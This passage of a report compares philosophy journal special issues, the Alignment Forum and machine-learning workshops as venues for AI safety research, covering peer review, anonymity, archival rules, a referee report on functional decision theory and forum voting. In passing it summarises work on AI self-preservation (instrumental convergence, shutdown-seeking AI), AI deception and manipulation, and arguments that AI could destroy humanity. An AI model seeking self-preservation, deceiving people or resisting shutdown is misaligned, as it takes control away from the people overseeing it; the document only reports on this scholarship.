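# Philosophy journals, the Alignment Forum and machine-learning workshops as venues for AI safety work

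## The venues, their readers and what counts as publication in each

AI safety is research on preventing or reducing the harms that AI systems cause. Much of it is engineering and experiment. Some of it is conceptual and deals with what words like "goal" or "deception" should mean when people apply them to a machine, or which conclusions about future systems follow from which assumptions. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers both do this conceptual work, which appears in philosophy journals, on a website called the Alignment Forum, and at workshops that accompany machine-learning conferences.

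*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) is a good example of such work. It turns the definition in the first sentence above into the strict condition that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms caused by AI systems. It then argues that this condition fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. The method is philosophical, but the evidence comes from a technical community, and it is mostly that community that would have to change its habits if the argument is right. The choice of venue for a paper like this largely determines who will read it.

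The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco organisation, ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023. It credits the fellows with eighteen papers on subjects such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) and corrigibility (whether a system's operators can correct it or shut it down). The fellows posted public drafts, wrote newspaper pieces and published in journals including *Inquiry* and *AI & Society*.

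### Special issues, forum posts and workshop papers

A special issue is a journal issue or online collection on one theme, usually with its own call for papers and guest editors. The call for Philosophical Studies' *Generative AI Companions* (2026) is typical. It lists three guest editors and a deadline of 1 June 2026, and its theme is what sort of thing a companion chatbot is and what follows morally from having a relationship with one. In 2023 the same journal called for papers on AI safety, with Kirk-Giannini and the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks as editors. The readers are philosophers. According to its *Aims and scope*, Philosophical Studies publishes only analytic philosophy, though it welcomes papers that apply formal techniques to philosophical problems. The guest editors choose the theme, referees assess the papers, and the journal publishes each accepted paper as a version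 of record, the fixed text that later writers cite. The editors of the philosophy journal Topoi tell prospective authors that special-issue articles often attract more citations and more relevant readers than ordinary ones. They make this claim in a call for papers, which is meant to attract submissions, so it deserves little weight without a comparison of citation counts.

The Alignment Forum carries technical and conceptual research on alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act in accordance with human values. The team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site, launched it in 2018 and still maintains it. It replaced a smaller site, the Agent Foundations Forum, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* describes a membership of researchers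 at AI laboratories, university centres and independent institutes, along with their collaborators. Members post directly, while other people's posts are reviewed first. Posts can cover anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab, including unfinished work. Each published post is a public page with a date, a score from readers' votes and a comment thread, which may contain a strong objection to the argument or may be empty.

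A workshop is a one- or two-day event attached to a machine-learning conference. At NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, the 2026 workshops last a single day. The conference first chooses the workshops, and each workshop's organisers then issue a call and choose the papers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) describe workshops as an informal venue for "discussion of work in progress" and ask organisers to recruit enough reviewers for three reviews per paper. The readers are mainly the people who attend. Others can find the paper later if the organisers leave it on OpenReview, the web platform that handles submissions. Authors typically present a poster, sometimes give a short talk, and spend a few hours talking with people who work on related problems.

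### Review, anonymity and archival status

In peer review, people who know the subject read a piece of work and advise on whether to publish it. Philosophy of Science's *Review process* is a standard example. The editor sends suitable submissions to two referees, may ask for further reports, and makes the final decision with associate editors. A large machine-learning conference follows the same principle but adds area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of each paper, and a period in which authors reply to their reviews.

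On the Alignment Forum, a member's post is public before anyone has assessed it. The forum's founders count readers' ratings as a form of "peer review" (the quotation marks are theirs). A popular post may get at least as much scrutiny as a journal article, since it may have dozens of expert readers where an article has two referees, but nobody has a duty to read a post. The founders of the Alignment journal, which is intended to combine features of all these venues, write that a few papers circulated online attract deep scrutiny, while anything short of the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They are promoting a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but the claim is plausible for any system that relies on volunteers choosing what to read.

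Under double-anonymous review (many journals still say "double-blind"), the author and the referees do not know each other's identities. *Philosophical Studies*, *Philosophy of Science* and the main NeurIPS conference all use it. *The Philosophical Review*'s *Submission Guidelines* describe a triple-blind system, in which the editors also do not learn the author's name until they have accepted or rejected the paper. In its handbook for the main conference, NeurIPS (2026) commits to publishing the reviews of accepted papers while still withholding the reviewers' names.

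A preprint is a version of a paper that the author makes public before or without peer review. Machine-learning researchers mostly use arXiv and philosophers PhilArchive. Preprints complicate anonymous review because a referee can find the author by searching for the title. Under the NeurIPS handbook, a preprint with the authors' names on it is not a reason for rejection, and the organisers instruct reviewers not to look for one, but "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may count as a violation. A forum post that makes the same argument as a submission can also identify the author. This is probably a bigger problem at a triple-blind journal, where an editor who has read the post already knows whose paper it is.

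A publication is archival if it counts as the version of record and bars the author from publishing the same work elsewhere. Journal articles and main-conference papers are archival, but preprints, forum posts and NeurIPS workshop papers are not. NeurIPS workshop papers never appear in the conference's proceedings (its published volume of papers).

This status constrains the order in which an author can use the venues. NeurIPS lets authors submit a paper to the main conference at the same time as a non-archival workshop, or afterwards. They can't do the reverse, because Zamzmi and colleagues rule out workshop papers that have already appeared at a machine-learning conference. Similarly, *Philosophy of Science* excludes work that has already appeared in print or is under review at another journal, according to its *Submissions* page. The editor decides whether a forum post counts as prior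 publication. The CAIS fellows posted drafts freely, which suggests that philosophers working on AI safety do not generally expect a public draft to prevent journal publication.

An author cannot publish the same paper in both a philosophy journal and a conference's proceedings, but can publish two related papers if they differ substantially. NeurIPS treats an author's other archival submissions as prior work, and may reject a paper that adds too little to them. A person who wants formal recognition from both fields therefore has to write two papers, which would differ anyway because the formats do. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text, including figures, while *Philosophy of Science* allows 9,500 words, including footnotes and references.

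### Why posts and workshop papers earn little credit

In machine learning, hiring committees, promotion committees and funders give credit for conference papers. The leading conferences review full papers and publish them in proceedings, so a conference paper is a finished publication. It usually comes out faster than a journal article. The founders of the Alignment journal attribute the speed partly to fixed deadlines for authors and reviewers. Submissions also arrive in one batch, so organisers can assign reviewers from among the people submitting.

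At most philosophy conferences, a speaker presents a draft, takes questions, and then revises the draft for a journal. Often there are no proceedings. The journal article is the first version that a referee has approved and the one that goes at the top of a CV. CAIS followed the same convention in the news list for its fellowship, labelling a paper in *Inquiry* "Journal Article" and a paper posted online "Draft Published".

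A workshop paper therefore lacks both the proceedings publication that a machine-learning committee usually counts and the journal publication that a philosophy committee usually counts. A forum post is even further from what either committee recognises. The founders of the Alignment journal say that workshops "do not provide formal publications for career progression", and that experts generally go unrewarded for reviewing work on forums because universities regard such review as informal. The NeurIPS rule on archival status largely supports their claim about workshops.

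What counts as publication seems to depend more on custom than on written rules. In the United Kingdom, where a national exercise grades university research, the *Output glossary and collection formats* defines a conference contribution as one published in proceedings. It also lets universities submit other contributions that meet the exercise's definition of research, and it has a separate category for working papers. Workshop papers could therefore qualify in principle, but universities seldom seem to submit them. *Output Evaluation*, an account of how the computing panel handled the 2014 exercise, records that the vast majority of submitted work was journal and conference articles. That evidence comes from one field in one country twelve years ago, and equivalent evidence for philosophy would be useful.

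The importance of formal publication depends on the researcher's career. A doctoral student looking for a university post can hardly ignore it, while a researcher at an AI laboratory or an independent institute may care much more about whether a few dozen relevant people read the argument within a month.

### Three meanings of "hybrid"

Some newer venues try to avoid the choice between these communities. In the rest of this report, a "hybrid venue" is one that deliberately draws its authors, reviewers or review methods from more than one of them. The Alignment journal, for example, has the archival status of a journal, reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and a discussion format modelled on internet forums.

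Publishers call a subscription journal "hybrid open-access" if authors can pay to make their own articles free to read. The term describes who pays, not who writes or referees, so a journal that publishes only analytic philosophy for analytic philosophers can still be hybrid.

The sociologist Michel Callon and his co-authors use the term "hybrid forums" for public debates in which experts, politicians and lay people argue over a technical matter that affects them all, such as where to bury nuclear waste. A hybrid venue for AI safety brings together two or three groups of specialists, usually without lay people. The Alignment Forum restricts direct posting to researchers whom its members already trust, so it is not a hybrid forum in Callon's sense either.

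### Who counts as a philosopher

To judge whether work crosses between the two communities, we classify authors by where they mostly publish. As a working definition, a philosopher is someone who publishes mostly in philosophy journals, and a machine-learning researcher is someone who publishes mostly at machine-learning conferences. Forum posts do not count towards either classification, so a person who writes only on the Alignment Forum belongs to neither group, however good their philosophy or mathematics is.

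Kirk-Giannini is fairly easy to classify as a philosopher. Rutgers University lists him as a member of its philosophy department since 2019, with a doctorate in philosophy and a CAIS fellowship in 2023. A year among safety researchers does not change his classification as long as most of his papers go to philosophy journals. An article in *AI & Society*, an interdisciplinary journal, does not count toward either classification.

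A philosopher who works at an AI laboratory is harder to classify. Suppose she has a doctorate in ethics and, over five years in the job, publishes two articles in philosophy journals and ten conference papers with engineers. The definition makes her a machine-learning researcher. This describes her training poorly but her audience reasonably well, and audience is what matters for finding out who uses whose work. However, when she cites a philosophy article in a conference paper, a simple count records machine learning taking up philosophy, even though she is a philosopher who has kept reading her own field. So few people write conceptual work on AI safety that a handful of such authors could account for much of the apparent exchange between the fields. Anyone who counts citations should do so both with and without these authors, and should be suspicious of a result that depends on which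 count they use. Sorting people by doctorate or employer would not solve the problem. The first would class her as a philosopher even if no philosopher had read her in years, and the second would class her as a machine-learning researcher even if she published only in ethics journals.

### What to ask of each venue

An author choosing among these venues, or a funder judging one of them, needs to know what the reviewers check, how long the process takes, who cites the work afterwards, and whether philosophers and machine-learning researchers both use it. A paper that is part philosophy and part machine learning can fail through a bad inference or a false claim about how models work, and a referee from one field may well miss the other field's kind of mistake. Review times need to be measured between two stated dates, because a "fast" venue may be fast only to a first decision. Use by both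 fields is a stricter test than citation, since an author can cite a paper in a list of ten without relying on anything in it.

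## Publishing in a philosophy journal special issue

Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks's AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* is a convenient example of the procedure because the call, the editors and the contents are all public. CAIS advertised the call on 20 June 2023 with a deadline of 1 November, which gave authors up to about four and a half months. The issue came out in July 2025.

### From the call to the printed issue

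The best reason to submit a paper to a special issue rather than to the journal's ordinary queue is probably that the guest editors are more likely to know suitable referees. A paper on whether a language model can lie needs a referee who knows how researchers probe such models, and an editor who works mainly on metaphysics may not know whom to ask. The drawback is that the author has to accept the guest editors' theme and deadline.

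Some special issues accept submissions by invitation only, such as *Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection in the same journal edited by Seth Lazar and three others. Deadlines can also change. In *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, Gordon (2025) announced on a philosophy mailing list in May, without giving a reason, that he and David Gunkel had extended the deadline for their issue of *Philosophical Studies* to 31 October.

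Authors have to anonymize the paper they submit. Philosophical Studies asks them to put their name and affiliation on a separate page and to omit or blank any reference that would identify them, then restore those references in the final version. Authors also have to say which issue the paper is for. Contributors to the normative theory collection selected its name from a menu of article types, and a paper with the wrong type would presumably have gone in with the ordinary submissions.

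Anonymity is hard to keep in a small field. Three fellows of CAIS's 2023 philosophy programme put drafts online before CAIS advertised the call: William D'Alessandro's *Is Deontological AI Safe?* on 27 May, Simon Goldstein's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* on 31 May and J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* on 14 June. All three later published articles in the journal's AI safety issue under the same or similar titles. Fellows also posted drafts on LessWrong, in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, to get feedback. Feedback is useful before a paper goes to a referee, but a referee who followed the subject in the summer of 2023 may well have known whose paper they were reading.

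Guest editors usually read the submissions first and decide which ones go to referees. They may reject a competent paper because it strays from the theme or because they already have two like it, and they often send no comments with a rejection at this stage. There seems to be no public record of how many papers the AI safety issue received or how many the editors rejected without sending them to referees.

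The referees then recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The American Philosophical Association collects authors' reports on their dealings with journals. For *Philosophical Studies*, authors report an average of 1.6 reviewers per paper and comments on 71 percent of submissions. A good many papers therefore probably had a single referee, which may well be too few for a paper that mixes philosophy and machine learning.

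If the referees see promise, the editors normally ask for changes before accepting the paper. The author can make the changes, argue against some of them in a covering letter, or take the paper elsewhere. Revising is usually worth the trouble: of the 131 verdicts on revised papers on the APA's page, 106 were acceptances. But in July 2025 a graduate student reported a rejection after a request for revisions, with a response time of 14 months.

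After acceptance, the publisher puts the article online, often well before the issue is complete. Lazar (2024), in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies*, announced in March that eight papers were available and a couple more would follow. One article in the collection, Linda Eggert's *Autonomised harming*, had been online since July 2023. The author may also have to pay a fee at this stage. Yampolskiy, in *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, called for papers on AI safety for the open-access journal *Philosophies*, which charges 1,400 Swiss francs per article and publishes each paper on acceptance.

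The printed issue adds volume and page numbers and puts related papers next to each other, but most interested readers have probably seen the articles by then. A few slow papers can delay the rest. The University of Hong Kong's record for *AI safety* (2025), with Herman Cappelen as first author, lists an issue date of 1 July 2025, twenty months after the submission deadline.

### The 22 articles

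KB, the national library of the Netherlands, lists 22 articles in volume 182, number 7, of *Philosophical Studies*. KB does not label it as the AI safety issue, and the journal seems to have no public page linking all 22 articles to the call for papers. The page numbers and titles are fairly good indirect evidence that all 22 belong to the special issue. The articles run from page 1495 to page 2078 with no room for anything else between them, and every title concerns AI or a thesis from the debate about its risks. An AI paper submitted outside the call could still have been included. The article on bias and conceptual engineering is the least obvious fit for a call on safety.

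KB gives only the first author of each article. A rough grouping by title looks like this:

- Human values and how to align AI with them (six articles): Gabriel on the fair treatment of competing claims, Zhi-Xuan on alternatives to preferences, Lloyd on bargaining between people who disagree, Millière on "shallow" alignment, Tubert on value misalignment, and D'Alessandro on deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.
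- Whether AI could bring about a catastrophe, and of what kind (five): Thorstad against the singularity hypothesis (roughly, that self-improving AI would soon leave human intelligence far behind), Cappelen on safety measures that might make things worse, Kasirzadeh on sudden and gradual routes to disaster, Boudry on natural selection as a model for AI, and Hong on why AI should not replace humanity.
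- Switching AI off (three): Goldstein, Thornley and Neth.
- What a rational artificial agent would do (three): Bales on whether it would avoid exploitation, and Gallow and Sharadin on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation.
- Problems that already arise with existing systems (three): Levinstein on lie detectors for language models, Tarsney on deception and manipulation, and Rudolph on bias.
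- The field itself (two): Harding on what AI safety is, and Long on whether protecting people from AI conflicts with protecting AI systems' own welfare.

### A narrow circle of authors

CAIS set up the fellowship to bring academic philosophers into the field. In *About Us*, CAIS calls the concepts of AI safety "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and describes philosophers as the right people to clarify them. The fellows were to find an unclear concept in the safety literature, analyse it, and publish the result. Guest speakers included the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Shelly Kagan and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. CAIS says the programme also aimed to encourage such research among other academic philosophers, and it lists the special issue as an outcome that the fellows "created".

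The fellowship and the issue overlap a good deal. Kirk-Giannini was a fellow, and Hendrycks founded CAIS. At least seven of the 22 first authors were fellows, according to CAIS's news list for the programme: D'Alessandro, Gallow, Goldstein, Harding, Long, Sharadin and Thornley. Kirk-Giannini brings the total to at least eight authors, since he and Harding co-wrote the issue's opening article, as PhilArchive's *Results for 'AI safety'* confirms. The true figure may be higher, because the list would omit any fellow without a news item. Six of the seven first authors have articles in just three of the groups above (switching AI off, rational agents, and the field itself), which contain eight articles in total. A reader who knows the philosophical literature on shutdown mainly from this issue therefore knows mostly the fellows' views on it.

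A sceptic could object that one organisation supported the research and had close ties to both editors, and that the results then appeared with a respected journal's approval. If the guest editors also chose the referees, they could have chosen people who already shared the fellowship's assumptions, and weak arguments could have got through without anyone acting in bad faith.

The reply is that the journal's referees work independently and do not know who wrote the paper. Double-blind review is the journal's documented general rule, and the call for this issue gives no sign of an exception. There seems to be no public account of who chose the referees, who made the final decisions on the fellows' papers, or who handled the paper that Kirk-Giannini co-wrote. Double-blind review would not settle these points, since the editors may still know the authors' names. In the British Philosophical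 Association's undated *Journal Survey*, all 40 journals that answered the question hid authors' names from referees, but only 14 hid them from editors.

The overlap seems weak evidence of favouritism. CAIS had picked philosophers to work full-time on the subject of the call, so they would probably have had many articles in the issue even if strangers had edited it. The contents are also less uniform than the sceptic would predict. Thorstad argues against a premise behind much of the concern about AI, and Cappelen's article is an argument that some safety measures could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. The acceptance rates for fellows and for everyone else would be better evidence. Until someone publishes them, we can reasonably assume, but not confirm, that the refereeing was independent.

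Other special issues chose their contributors differently. The normative theory collection was invitation-only, although its ten articles went through the journal's standard double-blind review. Yampolskiy's call was open, but he also promised "papers from leading AI Safety researchers", so he evidently expected to know some of the contributors. He invited papers on everything from bias to superintelligence and welcomed contrarian views. *Moral Philosophy and Politics* ran a smaller symposium on AI in 2022, with five articles on subjects such as automated government decisions and the regulation of AI. Its guest editor, Mathias Risse, did not write any of them. Keeping editors out of their own issues is the simplest way to avoid the question raised by Kirk-Giannini's article, but it has a drawback in a new field, where the people best placed to edit an issue often have something to contribute.

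### Acceptance rates and waiting times

*Philosophical Studies* reports a median of 24 days from submission to first decision, but a referee's verdict will probably take longer. Authors who reported to the APA waited 4.2 months on average. PJIP, a website that collects statistics on philosophy journals, lists an average of 3.67 months for *Philosophical Studies* in its *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)*, based on 106 reports from those years. The same results list 1.47 months for *Ergo* and 3.52 for *Synthese*.

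These figures are compatible. PJIP's *Philosophy Journal Statistics Pages* (2024) notes that journals from Springer, which publishes *Philosophical Studies*, state medians, while most others state means. A median of 24 days means half of all submissions get an answer within that time, and most of those answers are presumably rejections without refereeing. Such rejections lowered the average at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, which took a mean of 42 days to reach a decision in 2024. A rejection without refereeing took 13 days, a rejection with reports 71 and a request for major revisions 78.

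Recent reports on *Philosophical Studies* have the same split. Ten authors reported to the APA between February and May 2026. Two received rejections within about three weeks, while five waited six months or more, including one who waited 18.6 months for a rejection. Reporting is voluntary, and authors with a grievance may be more likely to report, but the journal's median doesn't show these long waits.

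The journal does not give an acceptance rate alongside its other figures. The APA's page lists 20.46 percent, which is 46 outright acceptances plus 106 acceptances after revision, divided by 743 initial verdicts. This is probably too high. Blog of the APA's *Insights from the American Philosophical Association's Journal Surveys Project* (2024) cautions that the survey is widely believed to overstate acceptance rates at most journals, presumably because authors prefer to report good news. PJIP also asked the journals themselves, and the average over 50 journals was 21.1 percent, but *Ethics* accepted only 1.5 percent, *The Philosophical Review* 2.2 percent and BJPS 10 percent. I guess that the rate at *Philosophical Studies* is closer to that of BJPS than to 20 percent.

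This is weak evidence about a special issue, which has a different pool of authors. If all 22 AI safety articles came through the call and the editors had accepted 5 percent of submissions, they would have received 440 papers in four and a half months. That seems far too many for such a small field. At 20 percent, they would have received 110, which is easier to believe. An author with a paper on the theme may therefore have had better odds than at the most selective journals, though this calculation rests on a guess.

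### A referee's report on functional decision theory

Referees' reports are normally private, so outsiders seldom learn what standard a philosophy journal applies. But Schwarz, who works on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose between options), published much of one report on his blog in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The report reviewed a version of *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which had been posted publicly. Schwarz said he published it because Yudkowsky and Soares are well-known figures from outside academia and he wanted to show why academic philosophers have been slow to take up their theory.

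Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to ruin a man unless he pays one dollar. Under causal decision theory, the man considers what each act would cause, and he pays. Under functional decision theory, he considers what would follow from each possible output of his decision procedure. People whose procedure outputs "refuse" are seldom blackmailed, because the blackmailer can predict their refusal, so the man refuses. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane", since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

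He thinks a published paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He recommended against this paper because he thought it met only the first of these standards, not because he disagreed with it. He writes that he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers.

Schwarz found the paper unclear because it moves between two definitions of functional decision theory. In some passages the agent considers what would happen if she performed an act, and in others what would happen if the theory recommended that act. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only after predicting that the agent will take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. The agent sees that the box is empty. If she took only that box, in the ordinary sense of those words, she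 would get nothing. But if the theory recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop the first definition and keep the second.

The second definition has a deeper problem. A decision function is a mathematical object, so if it outputs A, the statement S that it outputs B is mathematically false. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if we suppose that S is true, it follows that the box is both full and empty. The same kind of problem arises for probabilities. Supposing S means setting P(S) = 1, but if the agent stays certain of arithmetic, and arithmetic entails that S is false, then coherent probabilities also require P(S) = 0. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no account of how such suppositions work, and called this the main open question for their theory.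 They also claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preference. Schwarz doubted this, because Joyce's theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

Schwarz's remaining complaints were more ordinary. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that agents who follow their theory "outperform" others, but Schwarz objected that this depends on how one measures performance, since an agent already facing the blackmailer does better by paying. The paper restricted the claim to "fair" problems, but he thought the claim was true only if "fair" was defined to suit the theory. He also objected that the paper did not mention two close predecessors, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and that its criticisms of rival theories contained several errors and relied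 on cases whose supposed lessons the defenders of those theories reject.

Schwarz recommended that the authors resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. He thought the decision was understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5 percent of submissions, but also that a few more rounds could probably have made the paper publishable. This is one referee's account, and the journal's correspondence is not public, but his objections are specific enough for readers to check against the public version of the paper.

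Defenders of functional decision theory replied online. *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, goes through his claims one by one and finds many unfair or wrong. A commenter on his blog argued that if the predictor is perfect, an agent who would refuse to pay never meets the blackmailer, so the case in which refusing goes badly cannot arise. The commenter added that if the predictor is merely very good, such cases are rarer than those in which refusing helps. Schwarz replied that he had meant imperfect predictors. He accepted that selfish agents who follow the theory often do better on average across a population, but he did not think this was the right test. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and admitted that he could not prove his test superior.

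A reader relayed another defence to Schwarz from LessWrong. It held that a person facing a blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of themselves inside the blackmailer's prediction, in which case their decision to pay or refuse determines whether the real person is ever threatened. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and saw no argument for why the point should matter to rational choice.

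These replies address whether the theory is true, but they do not supply the missing literature or fix the shifting definition. The editors could therefore have been right to reject the paper even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about decision theory. The two sides also talked in different places. Schwarz's piece was reposted on LessWrong as *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, where one reader says he won't bother to comment on Schwarz's blog because he thinks Schwarz is confused about the theory. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly because academic decision theorists had discussed the theory so little in public, and he cited Schwarz as the one exception.

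A related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), presented the same theory and was published in a leading journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*. It shares an author with the rejected paper, so neither the theory nor Soares's position outside academia can have made publication impossible. According to its abstract, it gives new counterexamples to both of the leading theories, including a case in which the best action is one that causal reasoning rules out. New counterexamples directly address Schwarz's complaint that the rejected paper's criticisms were largely unoriginal. It may also have helped that Benjamin Levinstein writes for philosophers (he is the first author of the article on lie detectors in the special issue on AI safety). But the two papers were reviewed separately, and no public report shows why this one succeeded. The comparison shows that the idea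 was publishable, but it is much weaker evidence about which changes made the difference.

### Publishing the critics with the article

In both of these cases, the journal published the article without its referees' objections. The first volume of *Philosophy of AI* instead opens with a target article, meaning one published together with invited or selected responses. Löhr, who edits the journal with Vincent Müller, describes it as double-blind and free for both readers and authors.

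*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It sorts the ways either premise could fail into four "survival stories". In two of them, AI never becomes that powerful. In the other two it does, but people survive because its goals keep it from destroying humanity or because they can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The paper uses these stories to roughly estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity.

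Four commentaries accompany the article. Rory Svarc defends alignment, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred discuss using automation to protect humanity, and Leonard Dung discusses how to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, credits the article with reversing the usual order of reasoning by starting from disaster and asking what could prevent it. Most people assume that humanity survives and then ask how likely a disaster is. Cappelen and colleagues published replies to all the critics on 25 December 2025.

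This serves readers better than the Schwarz case because the objections are signed and published alongside the article, and the authors had to answer them in the same place. Readers can consult Dung's paper before relying on the probability estimates. An author is guaranteed several specialist readers, but their criticism stays on the permanent record.

The format still draws on a narrow circle of people. Cappelen sits on the journal's advisory board, and he and Goldstein also have articles in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Müller was a guest speaker at the CAIS fellowship. The same pattern appears in the journal's collection on language and AI. *Philosophy of AI* called for anonymised papers of around 8,000 words for the collection. Mitchell Green, one of its guest editors, also wrote an article for it, a response to Steffen Koch, who then replied. In the editorial, Löhr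 does not say how the journal chose the commentators on *AI Survival Stories*, or whether referees read the commentaries before they appeared.

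## Posting on the Alignment Forum

Any LessWrong user whose first comment has passed moderation can object to an argument in an Alignment Forum post on the day it appears, without being selected as a commentator, and the author can reply the same day. This speed was a large part of the founders' reason for building a website.

### Why the founders did not start a journal

The developers of the AI Alignment Forum announced a test version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum. In the launch announcement, the developers (Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock) wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could now offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They also wanted to give people in the field, whom they estimated at 50 to 100, a place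 to talk to each other, because no existing blog or site was set up for that.

The forum clearly lets people publish quickly, and they have used it. By August 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. The 34 people who answered a survey during the test period had predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day.

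The "more comprehensive" claim is harder to defend. Nine thousand comments on two thousand posts is an average of four or five per post, which doesn't show how many of the comments check an argument. By 2021 the founders were making a much weaker claim, "distributed rating of quality", which is a fair description of voting. Around the start of 2023, a member of the team wrote that he had neglected the forum's design for quite a while and that things weren't working that well.

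### Members, and everyone else

The current rules appear in the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (August 2021). The forum has about 50 to 100 members, the same range as in 2018. Members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. The administrators are likely to offer someone membership only after several existing members are excited about that person's work. A job in alignment research does not qualify someone for membership.

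Most people with posts on the forum are not members. A moderator explained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that a member is more like a curator than an author, so the team invites only people it trusts to choose what others read. The researcher who raised the issue had co-written a post on the forum but could not join. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than that post onto the forum, and he warned that a system based on trust could look like an old boys' club. The moderator told him that he did not currently meet the standard for membership, but conceded that the team might have a blind spot about his area, transparency (also called interpretability).

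*How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?* provides some support for the complaint. In it, a moderator describes going through old applications before an event and approving three or four people. People usually got in by writing good comments on LessWrong, attending certain events, or having done good alignment work that led the moderator to recognise their name. A philosopher with a strong publication record but no friends in the field would probably have had to start by commenting on LessWrong.

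Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the piece to the AI Alignment Forum, or they can submit it to the forum directly. The forum tells direct submitters that they will get a decision within three days and, if the post is rejected, at least one sentence of explanation. Meanwhile, the post goes up on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it and the author can edit it. The administrators treat discussion there by several forum members as a sign that the post belongs on the forum.

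The queue was a concession, since a moderator had earlier argued against having one. The moderator said that giving feedback on every submission would occupy two or three full-time staff, and that rejections without feedback would make people angry. One sentence of feedback is a compromise that takes little staff time, but an author can't learn much from it.

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database. The software copies every forum post and comment to LessWrong automatically, but a LessWrong comment reaches the forum only if someone promotes it. A person who reads a post on the forum may therefore miss an objection made under the same post on LessWrong.

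### A newcomer's first post

LessWrong's moderators read every new user's first post and first comment before it goes live. The site warns newcomers in its user guide that it holds writing about AI to particularly high standards. According to the Alignment Forum's FAQ, a submission will be published on LessWrong whether or not the forum accepts it, but a newcomer's first post presumably has to pass the moderators' review first.

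The moderators' standard reasons for rejection, listed in LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, include an unclear introduction, inferences that don't follow from the premises, and failure to address earlier discussion of the topic. Most would be good reasons at a philosophy journal too, but here earlier discussion includes LessWrong posts. A philosopher who knows the journals but has never read LessWrong could be rejected for ignoring those posts, much as Schwarz faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for ignoring Fisher and Gauthier. Another standard reason is "missing some rationality basics", such as the habit of putting numbers on one's uncertainty, which many good philosophers don't have.

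Unlike a journal, LessWrong puts rejected posts on a public page so that readers can check the moderators' judgement. The page leaves out the author's username and usually gives a reason for the rejection. After accepting an author's first post, the moderators tend to watch the next few as well.

LessWrong's newest rule, in force since early 2026, requires authors to use a marked block for any text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. Software rejects a post if its unmarked text scores above a threshold on an AI detector. This now applies to established users as well as new ones.

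### How votes decide what people see

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the totals affect how prominently the site displays them. The votes are not equal. In a table by jimrandomh and other contributors to LessWrong's documentation, a user's voting power depends on karma, the points that other people's votes have given them. An ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth much more in experienced hands:

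| Karma | Value of a strong vote |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

One enthusiastic veteran can therefore outvote a dozen newcomers. A critic on LessWrong said this made him trust the scores less, because the system relies on powerful users to restrain themselves. A member of the team replied that it should make him trust the scores more, because on most of the internet a popular thread fills with new users whose votes swamp everyone else's. This is a good reply to the worry about crowds, but weighted votes don't correct a mistake that the veterans share.

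The Alignment Forum has a separate karma score. An author can earn it and vote with it once a member or administrator has promoted any of their work.

Readers can vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it. Posts have only the quality vote. The user guide asks people to keep quality and agreement separate when voting on posts too, but the score doesn't show whether they did. A post with 150 points may contain a careful argument that most readers reject, or a weak argument for a conclusion they already held.

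### Comments, replies and the annual review

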